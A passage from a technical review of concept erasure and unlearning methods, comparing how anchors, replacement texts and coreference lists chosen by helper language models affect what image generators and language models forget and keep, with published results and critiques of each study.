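If SELECT keeps two candidates, the Clumber spaniel drops out. Suppose two prompts about springers have perplexities of 40 and 60, which become 40 and 50 with "beagle", and 50 and 60 with "Border collie". The beagle scores (40/40 + 60/50)/2 = 1.1 and the Border collie (40/50 + 60/60)/2 = 0.9. The beagle becomes the anchor, and SELECT protects the Border collie.

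SELECT uses the Clumber spaniel neither as an anchor nor as a protected concept. It was the best anchor for the springer in Bui and colleagues' experiment, and as the springer's closest relative it probably needs protection the most. SELECT draws its protected concepts only from the candidates that pass the BERT filter, so the filter can remove the neighbours that an edit is most likely to harm. Removing close neighbours makes sense when choosing an anchor, because too much overlap can leave traces of the target, but it is much harder to justify when choosing what to protect.

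The second score has a weakness too. Unusual names tend to raise a prompt's perplexity, so a familiar candidate can score well simply because it is familiar.

### Testing five types of anchor

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea behind SELECT separately from its scoring. They erased ten targets, among them the cat, the corgi, Pikachu, the Eiffel Tower and the knife, and changed only the anchor. Each target had six sibling anchors and two anchors of each other type. The table shows one example of each type for "corgi", with the averages over all ten targets:

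| Type of anchor | Example for "corgi" | Target suppression | Damage to neighbours | Damage to a wider pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the target | Pembroke corgi | 0.0423 | 0.0138 | 0.0085 |
| Looks similar | dachshund | 0.1008 | 0.0198 | 0.0125 |
| Generic or empty | dog | 0.1292 | 0.0256 | 0.0147 |
| Sibling | poodle | 0.1552 | 0.0229 | 0.0127 |
| Far and unrelated | banana | 0.2529 | 0.0454 | 0.0252 |

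Target suppression is the fraction by which the model's response to the target fell, and damage is the fraction by which its response fell for concepts the edit should have left unchanged.

Siblings suppressed the target more than generic anchors did and harmed other concepts less, which is the strongest evidence in the table for choosing an anchor to suit the target. The comparison with unrelated anchors is less clear, because they suppressed the target far more than siblings did but caused about twice the damage. Siblings still had the best ratio, with 6.8 units of suppression for each unit of damage to neighbours, compared with 5.6 for unrelated anchors. Zhang and colleagues rank the types by a combined score that gives no extra credit for suppression beyond a threshold, and this also favours siblings. A developer whose priority is removing something dangerous might still prefer unrelated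 anchors.

The response appears to be a CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text and stays well above zero even when the two are unrelated. A suppression of 0.1552 therefore does not mean that the generator still drew the target 84% of the time. In a separate test with "cat", the share of images that CLIP classified as cats fell from 100% to zero, while the CLIP score fell only 24%, from 27.73 to 21.01.

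This also complicates another of their findings. They erased about 300 concepts with seven types of anchor and found that celebrities almost disappeared on average, while objects and artistic styles kept over 80% of their original response. To see where each edit acted, they copied one layer at a time from the edited model into the original and measured how much the target concept faded. For celebrities, the effect was concentrated in the equivalent of about 4 of the 16 layers they examined, compared with about 10 for objects and styles. They concluded that concepts spread over more layers are more sensitive to the choice of anchor.

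The published averages, however, imply that the original response was about 0.95 for celebrities and 0.3 for the other two categories. Zhang and colleagues seem to have used a face detector's accuracy for celebrities and CLIP scores for the rest, so the categories are not really comparable. Better evidence comes from within each category, where concepts spread over more layers did keep more of their response, with correlations of about 0.4.

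### Results on nine objects

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues combined SELECT with SPEED, an editor that calculates the new weights directly instead of training the model step by step. They erased nine objects and characters one at a time and compared SELECT with a fixed general anchor, "ground". The figures are the average percentages of images that CLIP recognised as the concept in the prompt:

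| Images of | "Ground" as anchor | SELECT |
|---|---|---|
| The target (lower is better) | 35.61 | 0.50 |
| Its synonyms (lower is better) | 44.07 | 7.63 |
| Nearby concepts (higher is better) | 91.62 | 92.53 |
| Unrelated concepts (higher is better) | 94.64 | 96.98 |

SELECT removed the targets almost completely and kept slightly more of everything else. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on the target. When "ground" was the anchor, CLIP still recognised 92% of the cat images and 74.5% of the dog images, but only 2% of the banana images and 0.5% of the pig images. Cats and dogs account for more than half of the 35.61% average.

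The test also doesn't show how much the scoring contributes. SELECT chose "dog" as the anchor for "cat", but DeepSeek's instructions already listed "dog", "raccoon" and "wolf" as a sample answer for "cat". People also choose this anchor without scoring, as in the short fixed list in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), which pairs "cat" with "dog" and "dog" with "cat". The numerical comparison on the nine objects includes only an empty prompt and "ground" as alternatives, so most of the gain might come from using any reasonable sibling. The retain sets of protected concepts also differed, with neighbours for SELECT and random objects for the fixed anchors.

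### Some editors depend less on the anchor

The anchor made much less difference in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, whose method rotates the model's weights instead of adding a correction to them. Averaged over five object classes, a classifier still recognised the target in 7.38% of images with an empty prompt as the anchor, 6.20% with a random anchor and 4.61% with the hand-picked anchors. Recognition of other classes stayed around 98% in all three cases.

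The same method also erased 100 celebrities at once, and using "car" as the anchor worked almost as well as using the method's usual anchor. With "car", a face detector recognised 4.48% of the erased people and 94.68% of those to keep, compared with 3.44% and 94.42% with the usual anchor. Zhang and colleagues also combined SELECT with this method, but they show only sample images, so it is unclear how much SELECT adds.

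*TEA* (2026) trains a small classifier to separate prompts that contain the target from safe prompts, then pushes the target's representation across the boundary between them. The anchors only mark the safe side, and the target is not moved toward any particular one. Erasure still worked when the anchors were the original prompts with the unwanted word deleted, so that "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". Deleting a word does not always make a prompt safe, because "a woman taking a bath" still suggests nudity.

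If an editor works nearly as well with a random anchor, an anchor carefully chosen by a helper offers little benefit, and a badly chosen one probably does little harm. Developers should therefore test how sensitive an editor is to the choice of anchor before spending much effort on it.

### Costs and conflicts between targets

SELECT's advantage was less consistent outside the nine objects. Zhang and colleagues erased 100 celebrities, tried to preserve 100 others, and measured how often a face detector still recognised each group. They combined the results in a harmonic mean, which is high only when both erasure and preservation are good. Under SPEED, SELECT raised this mean from 81.99 with the general anchor "a person" to 87.99. Under MACE, the mean fell slightly, from 87.30 to 86.33. MACE had already erased nearly everyone with "a person", so SELECT could improve erasure only slightly.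 It reduced recognition of the erased celebrities from 2.49% to 1.57%, but also reduced recognition of the others from 79.02% to 76.88%.

For nudity and sexual content, SELECT used anchors such as "a gardener in overalls and long sleeves". In images from a standard set of risky prompts, a detector found 15 exposed body parts under SPEED and 33 under MACE, compared with 75 and 80 when the anchor was "a person wearing clothes". But ordinary images became less like the original model's. Zhang and colleagues found that FID, which is lower when two collections of images are more alike, rose from 25.77 to 31.55 under SPEED and from 9.20 to 14.28 under MACE. When erasing 100 artistic styles, SELECT also made the erasure stronger but slightly weakened the styles meant to be kept.

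Erasing related targets together causes another problem. SELECT pairs "cat" with "dog" and "dog" with "cat", which is fine if a developer erases only one of them. If a developer erased both using these pairs, the edited model would learn to draw dogs for "cat" and cats for "dog", because both anchors refer to the original model. It could therefore still draw both animals. Excluding other targets from the candidates prevents this, but it also removes many of the best siblings.

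The retain sets can also conflict, since one target's protected neighbour may be another target. For celebrities and artistic styles, Zhang and colleagues therefore switched off SELECT's selection of retain sets and gave every method the same 100 concepts to keep, so those experiments test only the choice of anchor. They suggest choosing all the anchors and retain sets jointly, but leave this to future work.

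Adaptive Guided Erasure also did worse with many related targets. When Bui and colleagues erased all 25 NetFive concepts at once, using the ImageNet list, the erased label was missing from the top five guesses for only 65.6% of images, compared with 78.3% for ESD, an older method. Adaptive Guided Erasure still preserved 75 other concepts better, at 91.8% to ESD's 72.1%. The concepts most closely related to each target were also being erased in this test, which may have left the search with poor replacements.

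### How far BERT corrects a language model's biases

Zhang and colleagues warn that a language model's semantic biases may affect how it scores anchors, and they offer the two numerical scores as a more independent check. The scores help in some ways. Anyone can recompute them and see why a candidate was chosen. BERT is a different model from DeepSeek, so the two won't make all the same mistakes. In the examples shown, for "car" and "blood", candidates with low overlap scores left fewer traces of the target.

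But BERT is less independent of DeepSeek than it seems. DeepSeek writes the list of associated words, and BERT only judges the candidates against that list, so an important association that DeepSeek leaves out can't affect the scores. BERT can also only reject candidates, so it can't add the best sibling if DeepSeek overlooks it. And because BERT learned from text written by people, it has biases, some of which DeepSeek probably shares.

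A low overlap score can also mean either that a candidate has little in common with the target, or that BERT has little information about the candidate and gives every word a low probability. The choice of celebrity anchors may reflect this problem. Lupita Nyong'o is the anchor for about 15 of the 100 erased celebrities, although DeepSeek was instructed to suggest a counterpart from the same field and, where appropriate, of the same gender. DeepSeek may have suggested her too often, or the scores may have favoured her, but the published results don't show which. Either way, the check did not prevent the repetition, and an edit meant to protect some people's likenesses redirects their names towards another real person.

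Neither score uses images. BERT can estimate whether "spots" is a likely word in a sentence about a beagle, but not whether this generator draws beagles that look like springers. A developer can check that before the edit by generating a few hundred images from each leading candidate and counting how many a classifier labels as the target. This check would have ruled out "chapel" as an anchor for "church", because the classifier labeled most of the chapel images as churches.

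## Writing the replacement text for a language model

An image generator can use one anchor for every prompt that names the target, but a language model needs replacements that fit each sentence. To make a model forget the Harry Potter books, for example, a developer can replace "Hogwarts" with another school, but a sentence about Harry's best friends needs two different friends. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) was an early attempt to produce such replacements automatically. It used GPT-4 to help edit the chat version of Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta. Researchers have since found serious weaknesses in the method, but it is still a useful example because GPT-4's contribution is fairly easy to separate from Llama's.

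Eldan and Russinovich first considered gradient ascent, which would train Llama to do worse on the books. But most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. Penalising the model for completing "Hello. My name is" with "Harry" would mainly damage its ability to write introductions. Llama also gave almost all the probability for Harry's best friend to "Ron" or "Hermione", so making "Ron" less likely would just make "Hermione" more likely. The researchers decided the model needed a plausible alternative, the word it would have predicted if it had never seen the books. They call this the generic prediction.

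### How the method finds generic predictions

Nobody had a version of Llama without the books, so Eldan and Russinovich did the opposite and trained a copy on them further. They call this copy the reinforced model. For each possible next token (a word or part of a word), a language model calculates a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a more likely token. If a token's logit rises after the extra training, the token is probably connected to the books. The method therefore lowers it:

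generic = baseline − α × ReLU(reinforced − baseline)

Here "baseline" is the original model's logit. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so tokens whose logits fell keep their baseline logits. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5.

This formula fails when the original model already gives the answer a high probability, because more training hardly changes the logits. It can also fail when the reinforced model moves probability from "Ron" to "Hermione", because the formula then lowers only "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" as the most likely word.

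To address this, Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages and asked it to list expressions peculiar to the books, with a replacement for each that would fit the text without being unique to it. The combined dictionary had about 1,500 entries. It replaced "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" with "Skyball", "Ron" with "Tom" and "house-elves" with "magic servants". A program made these substitutions throughout the text, and the original Llama then predicted the next token at every point in the result.

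The full method replaces the baseline logits in the formula with the logits from the translated text. The token with the highest result becomes the training label. Eldan and Russinovich then trained Llama to predict these labels from the original text.

Renaming Harry to "Jon" inside the model would have been simpler, but a user could then ask about Jon and translate the answer back. Training on the original text is instead meant to break the link between Harry Potter and Hogwarts. The edit took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 184,000 processor-hours to train Llama.

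### One sentence from start to finish

Suppose a passage begins "At Hogwarts, Harry played Quidditch." With GPT-4's dictionary, it becomes "At Mystic Academy, Jon played Skyball." To find the label for the last word, the original Llama receives "At Mystic Academy, Jon played" and the reinforced model receives "At Hogwarts, Harry played". With invented logits, and treating each word as one token, the calculation might be:

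| Possible next word | Llama, translated text | Reinforced model, original text | Increase | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quidditch | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 − 5 × 4 = −12 |
| football | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| chess | 6 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6 − 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 |

In this example, a school of magic still makes Llama favour "Quidditch" after the translation, and the reinforced model corrects this. During training, Llama receives "At Hogwarts, Harry played" and learns to continue with the label, "football". The label isn't "Skyball", because Llama makes its prediction before that word appears.

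### Which choices were GPT-4's

GPT-4 selected the expressions to replace and generated their replacements in Llama's input. The labels came from the predictions of Llama and its reinforced copy, so GPT-4's words could become labels only if Llama predicted them. In a published training passage, the label for "Ron" is "her" and for "wands" is "gaze". Both fit their sentences but would be strange dictionary entries, so they almost certainly came from Llama. The label for one "Harry" is "Jack", although the printed dictionary gives "Jon". "Jack" may be Llama's prediction or GPT-4's replacement from another passage.

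It is even harder to trace what the edited model wrote after training. Some of the published results are:

| Subject of the prompt | Original Llama | Edited Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Who Harry Potter is | the hero of Rowling's novels | a British actor, writer and director |
| Harry's two best friends | Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger | a talking cat and a dragon |
| Where Ron and Hermione went | the Gryffindor common room | the park, to play basketball |
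| Where to study the Dark Arts | a reply by Professor McGonagall | the "Academy of the Dark Arts" |
| The goblins' building in Diagon Alley | Gringotts Wizarding Bank | the "Academy of Magic" |
| An insult for people with non-magical parents | Mudblood | Mudblood |

The two academies may come from GPT-4's "Mystic Academy", but "academy" is a common word in fantasy, and Llama could have produced it without GPT-4's influence. For the goblins' building, the probability of "Academy" as the next word rose from practically zero to 25% during the edit, even though the building is a bank. Repeating the edit with "Mystic College" in the dictionary would help to settle whether the word came from GPT-4.

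GPT-4 may have influenced the setting more generally. It replaced magical terms with other magical terms, such as "Apparition" with "Teleportation", so the translated books were still about magic. Non-magical replacements might have led to less magical predictions. But the prompts also mention wizards and goblins, so the fantasy in the answers may not come from the dictionary.

The description of Harry Potter as a British actor probably came from Llama, since none of the 11 dictionary entries that Eldan and Russinovich printed mentions acting. Llama may have treated "Harry Potter" like any unfamiliar British name. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) gives a longer version of the answer, in which he is known for the television comedies *The Inbetweeners* and *Cuckoo*.

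Without the dictionary, the method did not work at all on basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. With the dictionary but no reinforced model, Eldan and Russinovich could match the full method's forgetting, but the edited model lost more of its general ability. Its score on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell from 0.66 to 0.61, while the full method left the score almost unchanged. GPT-4's substitutions therefore seem to have caused most of the forgetting, and the reinforced model made the edit less harmful.

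Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that GPT-4 already knew the books, which probably helped it to recognise their special terms. A helper model might do worse with a private document. In preliminary experiments, GPT-4 could still extract useful terms without knowing the text beforehand. Eldan and Russinovich also suggest looking for phrases that are unusually frequent in the text. They expect textbooks and other non-fiction to be harder because they have fewer unique names and more abstract ideas.

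### When Harry introduces himself as Jon

GPT-4's replacements can become training labels when they have already appeared in a passage. Suppose Harry walks up to someone and says that his name is Harry, and GPT-4 replaces "Harry" with "Jon". Llama has already seen "Jon" in the translated passage, so it predicts "Jon" again when the character gives his name. The edited model is then trained on the original text with that prediction as the label, and learns that Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that such labels made the model's writing inconsistent.

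Once a dictionary expression has appeared in a passage, the method stops counting its later appearances in training and lowers the logits of its replacements. These two repairs help keep GPT-4's words out of the labels, which may be why none of the 15 published completions contains any of the 11 printed replacements.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, use a more direct fix. Before training, they move the probability that the original model gives to the replacement name back to the real name. To show why this matters, they skipped this step and used "Donald Trump" as the replacement for the actress Dany Robin. The edited model then gave Trump's birth name when asked for hers.

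They also average the predictions from 20 replacement names. Suppose one name makes Llama give London a 60% chance of being the person's birthplace, and another makes it give Berlin 60%. If neither name makes the other city likely, the average for each is about 30%. With 20 names, no city stands out, and answers such as "I don't know" become more likely. In repeated runs, using more names reduced fabrication and made the results more consistent. In a test with fictitious authors, however, using a single name produced a model more like one that had never learned about them.

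GPT-4 supplied the names, and lesser-known ones worked better. For book titles, it wrote close variants, such as "Slate Tales" for "Shale Stories", so the edited model could still guess a book's subject from its title, as any reader could.

### What remained in the edited Llama

Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with a familiarity score, which is based on how often the model's text reveals knowledge of the books. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. GPT-4 also wrote the 300 test prompts and scored the answers while Eldan and Russinovich were tuning the method, but they checked the final answers themselves because GPT-4 was inaccurate.

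In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) also found much lower familiarity in the released model, but they argue that the score favors this method because it rewards a model for avoiding the books' special terms, which is what the training teaches. When they asked trivia questions instead, the edited model did about as well as the original, and slightly better on short answers. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. For easy questions, the classifiers identified the right answer as accurately in the edited model as in the original.

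The model therefore still stored much of the knowledge, and people could often retrieve it by asking directly. Further training on about a tenth of the books' text restored most of the lost familiarity, though this is weaker evidence because the model could have learned some of what it wrote from that text. The edit also reduced familiarity with related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

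*Erase or Hide?* (2025) offers a possible explanation for results like these. It found that unlearning methods tend to create neurons that suppress an answer, while the neurons that originally supported the answer remain. Eldan and Russinovich's method trains the model only to produce different output, which doesn't require removing the old knowledge.

### Overriding a fact or suppressing it

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, argue that replacement methods add knowledge instead of removing it. Their example is the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau, Germany. A model trained on replacement text may answer "Berlin" when asked where he was born, but still choose Rantzau from a list. They found such methods often fail on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

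False replacements can also affect other facts. After Sun and colleagues used a version of Liu and colleagues' method on Wattenbach, the edited model placed Rantzau itself in the state of New York. They propose training the model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability, which needs no replacement fact. Their model declined to answer about 93% of open-ended questions about the people it was supposed to forget.

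Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, compared Eldan and Russinovich's method, which they describe as overriding, with suppression by gradient ascent. Their gradient ascent included a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on a retain set. They tested both methods on four models, using questions about Harry Potter and United States senators. The edited models still recalled 14.8% of the Harry Potter facts after overriding and 13.1% after suppression. For senators, the figures were 30.8% and 20.0%.

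They also scored how strongly each prompt is connected to the rest of a subject. Each name in the prompt adds 0.85^d to the score, where d is the number of links from that name to the nearest central character or senator. Two names are linked if they appear together in the source text. A central character adds 1, and someone two links away adds 0.72. Before unlearning, the models recalled facts more often when the prompt had a high score, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations stayed positive after overriding, at 0.16 to 0.33, but became negative after suppression, at −0.14 to −0.25.

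Shah and colleagues conclude that overriding leaves the paths to a fact largely intact, while suppression damages them. When they rewrote prompts to name more connected people or things, recall rose after overriding and fell after suppression, which supports this view. But the added names may also have worked as hints, and the negative correlations explain only about 2–6% of the variation in recall.

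Stronger removal would be less attractive if it did more damage elsewhere, but Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, found that suppression did less. They had models forget real public figures and divided the loss of accuracy on other knowledge by the loss on the knowledge to forget. They call the result the retain cost. For Llama-3-8B, the results include:

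| Method | Accuracy on knowledge to forget (%) | Accuracy on knowledge to keep (%) | Retain cost | Score on a hallucination test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92.3 | 92.1 | – | 70.8 |
| Suppression by gradient ascent | 46.8 | 79.3 | 0.28 | 65.7 |
| Training on refusals | 51.7 | 74.1 | 0.44 | 85.1 |
| Training on alternative answers | 28.1 | 52.8 | 0.61 | 45.4 |
| Training on false passages | 62.4 | 53.2 | 1.30 | 38.2 |

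A higher score on the last test means fewer hallucinations. Both methods that taught false information made the model much less reliable on unrelated questions. The high score for refusals is misleading, because refusing too often seems to raise a model's score on the test.

Ye and colleagues trace part of the damage to contradictions in the replacement text. One passage might give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo, so training pulls the weights in conflicting directions. To prevent this, they had a language model write one consistent false profile for each person and base all the passages on it. Accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to forget fell from 48.8% to 37.6%, while accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep hardly changed. Mixing in even 10% of the old passages removed the benefit.

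These results apply only partly to the Harry Potter method, which trains on Llama's predictions instead of invented biographies. They apply more directly to methods such as *CiPO* (2026), in which a language model writes a plausible wrong answer to each question. *CiPO* instructs the model to change every relevant fact but shows it only one question at a time, so its answers may contradict each other. Suppression avoids this problem but gives the developer little control over what the edited model outputs instead.

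### Replacement answers in knowledge editing

In knowledge editing, the best replacement answer depends on the editor. Hossain and Kagal tested their three replacements ("dummy", a wrong answer and an evasive answer written by GPT-4) with ROME and two other editors, IKE and WISE. IKE adds examples of the edit to the prompt without changing the weights, and WISE stores edits in a separate memory.

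A statistical test compares each edited model with one that had never seen the facts. It gives a high value when the two behave alike, and a value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting. ROME passed only when the replacement text was "dummy", at 0.121, and IKE only when it was the wrong answer, at 0.249. IKE also kept far more general ability, scoring 0.473 compared with 0.153 for ROME and 0.614 for the model that had never seen the facts. GPT-4's evasive answers did not pass with any editor. One of them combines a claim to have no information about an author's books with a recommendation of *Pride and Prejudice*, so the editor has to teach an unrelated fact along with the refusal. WISE never passed, but its software did not apply the edits when generating text, so its results are weak evidence about the replacements.

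Refusals can also be too general. Li and colleagues compared stock versions of "I don't know" with refusals that the model wrote for each question and that named the question's subject. With the tailored refusals, the editors WISE and AlphaEdit worked better on rephrased questions, and 20 human judges found the answers more relevant. The judges also trusted AlphaEdit's answers more, but WISE's slightly less.

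Stock refusals are practical because many questions can share one. ROME and the related editor MEMIT usually break down after too many separate edits. Li and colleagues therefore grouped the questions in fives, with one refusal per group, which reduced 80 edits to 16. On a scale where 2 means perfect forgetting with nothing else lost, ROME scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, almost the same as AlphaEdit.

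## Deciding what counts as the same concept

A replacement is of little use if it covers only the exact words in the developer's request. After a developer erases Snoopy from an image generator, a user can still ask for "Charlie Brown's dog". Both expressions refer to the same character, so the edit should cover both. Other cases are less clear, and a helper model that lists the expressions to cover has to decide them.

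### Coreference, membership, association and resemblance

Two questions separate most cases: whether the expression covers only the target, and whether it covers all of the target.

| Relation | Target | Expression | Only the target? | All of the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Snoopy | Charlie Brown's dog | yes | yes |
| Membership | cat | Siamese cat | yes | no |
| Association | Tom Cruise | Mission: Impossible | no | no |
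| Resemblance | dog | wolf | no | no |

An erasure should remove coreferences and members. Look-alikes should stay, and so should broader terms such as "animal".

Association is harder, because a prompt can produce the target without referring to it. Liu, An and colleagues (2024), in *RealEra*, point out that "A still of Mission Impossible" can still produce Tom Cruise's face after a developer has erased his name. They try to erase such associated concepts too, and their examples for "airplane" include "An-225 Mriya" and "airport". The An-225 is a particular aeroplane, so it must be erased, but a developer erasing aeroplanes may well want to keep airport terminals. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the field still has no standard definition of an associated concept.

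Xue and colleagues define coreferences as synonyms and "all possible expressions that may lead to the same conceptual understanding". One of their examples is "the 45th President of the United States" for Donald Trump, which names the same person. Another is "Siamese cat" for "cat", which is a kind of cat. Treating both as coreferences is harmless when the target is a broad class, because its synonyms and its members must all be erased. But listing "cat" as a coreference of "Siamese cat" would be a serious mistake, because every other breed would be erased too. *DyME* avoids this by recording which concepts belong to which broader ones. To erase a whole brand, it switches on a separate small set of weights for each concept under that brand, and none for anything else.

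### How CRCE uses its lists

CRCE, the method of Xue and colleagues, extends ESD, an older erasure method. At each training step, ESD has the frozen original model predict the noise twice, once with the target's name and once with an empty prompt. The difference is the effect of the name. ESD then trains the edited copy to go equally far in the opposite direction:

anchor = old(empty) − [old(t) − old(empty)]

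If one number in the prediction is 5 with the empty prompt and 7 with "dog", the anchor is 3. The anchor is a prediction calculated from those two values, so the helper doesn't need to name a replacement.

ChatGPT-o1's lists of what to erase and what to keep come in afterwards. Ten of the 15 entries on each list take part in training, and the other five test whether the edit generalises. The certainty ratings become weights C, which fall in steps of 0.2 from 1.0 for "Very High" to 0.2 for "Very Low". CRCE minimises this sum, where D is again the squared difference between two predictions:

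D(new(t), anchor) + (1/M) × Σ C(c) × D(new(c), anchor) + (1/N) × Σ C(r) × D(new(r), old(r))

The second term pushes coreferences c towards the target's anchor, and the third holds the retained concepts r in place. Each of the 500 training steps randomly samples M = 5 coreferences and N = 3 retained concepts.

### What one doubtful entry does

The erase list for "horse" includes "equine", rated "High". But equines are the whole horse family, including the zebra (also rated "High"), donkey, mule and onager, which are all on the list of concepts to keep.

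"Equine" comes up in half the steps with a weight of 0.8/5 = 0.16, so its weight averages 0.08 over the training run. "Zebra" comes up in three steps out of ten with a weight of 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27, which also averages 0.08. M and N cancel out, so an entry's average weight is always a tenth of its rating.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the generator treats the two words alike, so that any change to one is also a change to the other. Let x be how far the edit moves them, from 0 for no change to 1 for all the way to the anchor. Up to a constant, the two entries add this to the sum:

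0.08 × (1 − x)² + 0.08 × x²

The minimum is at x = 0.5, which leaves zebras half erased. The minimum always falls where x equals the erasing weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If ChatGPT-o1 had rated "equine" as "Very Low", the erasing weight would be 0.02 and x would be 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. x reaches zero only if the entry is deleted.

If the generator can change the two words separately, the rating matters even less. The erasing term is then smallest at x = 1 regardless of its weight, so a low rating slows the erasure but doesn't limit how far it goes. CRCE does not treat the ratings as probabilities either. If "Normal" meant a 60% chance that an entry belonged on the erase list, the sum should also include a term for keeping the entry, weighted at 40%.

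### Lists against random points

RealEra, Liu and colleagues' method, makes random changes to the target's embedding, within limits on distance and cosine similarity, instead of using a list of related expressions. It redirects the resulting points to the neighbourhood of the anchor. It also samples points farther out and trains the model to leave them unchanged. When Liu and colleagues erased "automobile", redirecting the nearby points cut recognition of synonyms from 22.20% to 3.18%, but also cut recognition of other classes from 98.87% to 88.21%. Protecting the farther points recovered most of that loss.

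Random points, however, are a poor substitute for real expressions. In a space with hundreds of coordinates, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction of any particular word. "Service dog" is 0.533 from "dog" in CLIP's space, so a random point 0.4 from "dog" would typically be √(0.533² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.67 from "service dog", which is farther away than "dog" itself.

Xue and colleagues compared the methods on 20 objects. The vision-language model Qwen2-VL judged whether each image showed the concept, and the table gives the percentage of images in which it did:

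| Method | Target (lower is better) | Unseen coreferences (lower is better) | Unseen retained concepts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83.33 | 91.60 | 80.63 |
| ESD | 3.33 | 39.92 | 69.89 |
| MACE | 2.10 | 9.05 | 68.84 |
| RealEra, rebuilt | 48.88 | 72.60 | 77.15 |
| CRCE with RealEra's sampling | 26.67 | 62.40 | 84.84 |
| CRCE | 1.25 | 26.31 | 79.56 |

CRCE beats RealEra in every column, but the comparison is probably unfair to RealEra. No official code was available, so Xue and colleagues rebuilt RealEra on top of ESD, and their version erased the target far less well than ESD alone. When Liu and colleagues tested the original RealEra on ten object classes, they reported 5.71% for the target and 8.37% for synonyms. They scored the results with CLIP, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because MACE's scores are similar in both papers.

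The fifth row is a better test of the lists because it keeps CRCE's formula and replaces only the listed concepts with random points. Using the lists instead reduced recognition of unseen coreferences from 62.40% to 26.31%, but also lowered retention by about five points. MACE removed even more coreferences without such a list, but it also lost more of the concepts it was meant to keep. The lists seem to improve the balance between erasing and keeping, but they are not essential for removing unseen coreferences.

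The 26.31% is also somewhat optimistic, because Xue and colleagues tried 16 combinations of M and N on the same test entries and chose the best. The other 15 gave between 31.40% and 55.80%, still well below the rebuilt RealEra. The four worst results all occurred when M and N were equal, for no obvious reason. Xue and colleagues suggest that too many entries interfere with each other, which could explain the 54.20% from 10 of each, but one of each did slightly worse, at 55.80%.

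### Fifteen descriptions of Tom Cruise

A class such as "dog" has enough members to fill a list of 15, but a person has none, so the helper has to list descriptions instead. For Tom Cruise, "Mission Impossible lead" and "Jerry Maguire lead" are reasonable coreferences, but the list also includes "Scientology adherent" and "box-office megastar", which describe many people. "Box-office megastar" could also describe Leonardo DiCaprio and Johnny Depp, who are both on the list of people to keep. Another entry mentions *Interview with the Vampire*, in which Cruise starred alongside Brad Pitt, who is also on that list.

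This is partly due to the instructions given to ChatGPT-o1, which prohibit vague descriptions but also require 15 entries, the last of which should be "the most vague or loosely related concept". The same problem occurs with fictional characters. For example, the entries for Katniss Everdeen, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, include "symbol of defiance".

The weak entries affect the test as well as the training. Four of the five expressions held back to test Tom Cruise's erasure are "charismatic screen presence", "producer and actor duo", "international film sensation" and "dramatic roles veteran". No generator would reliably draw Cruise from these. Across all 15 celebrities, Qwen2-VL recognised the person in only 17.94% of the images that the unedited generator made from unseen coreferences, so there was little for CRCE to remove when it reduced this to 1.29%.

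The loose entries did little visible harm to other celebrities. Qwen2-VL still recognised 87.02% of the images of unseen people the edit was meant to preserve, compared with 68.37% after ESD. But those prompts name the people, so the test doesn't cover what happens when a user asks for a box-office megastar and means someone other than Tom Cruise.

### Why erasing the Joker removed Batman

The Joker's coreferences included "Gotham City antagonist", and the generator lost Batman as well as the Joker. Xue and colleagues attributed this to the generator's associations and defended the list. They argued that the helper had understood the language correctly, but that even a reasonable list could not overcome those associations.

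This explanation is plausible, but it does not fully justify the list. The Penguin and the Riddler are also Gotham City antagonists, so "Gotham City antagonist" does not identify the Joker specifically. The phrase also breaks one of the paper's rules if "Gotham City" makes the generator draw Batman. The instructions reject "Frequent co-star with Bruce Willis" as a description of Samuel L. Jackson because the generator would draw Willis instead.

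Xue and colleagues also don't show an edit made without the phrase. The Joker and Batman appear together in many pictures, so erasing the Joker by name alone might have damaged Batman anyway. Repeating the edit without the phrase would show how much of the damage the phrase caused. Generating test images from each phrase before the edit, as with anchors, would also reveal any phrase that produces someone else.

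### Do the certainty ratings matter?

Xue and colleagues tested the ratings by setting them all to 1 or adding random noise to them. They conclude that accurate ratings are essential, especially for coreferences. Their results for objects include:

| Coreference weights | Retained-concept weights | Unseen coreferences recognised (%) | Unseen retained concepts recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-o1's | ChatGPT-o1's | 26.31 | 79.56 |
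| All 1 | All 1 | 36.00 | 79.78 |
| All 1 | ChatGPT-o1's | 27.53 | 76.59 |
| ChatGPT-o1's | All 1 | 34.36 | 82.29 |
| With noise of 0.2 | With noise of 0.2 | 31.76 | 78.88 |
| With noise of 0.4 | With noise of 0.4 | 32.58 | 79.76 |

Flat weights weakened the erasure of coreferences, raising the figure from 26.31% to 36.00%. But the third and fourth rows suggest a different reason from the one Xue and colleagues give. Ignoring the ratings for coreferences made a difference of only about one point, while ignoring those for retained concepts made a difference of eight.

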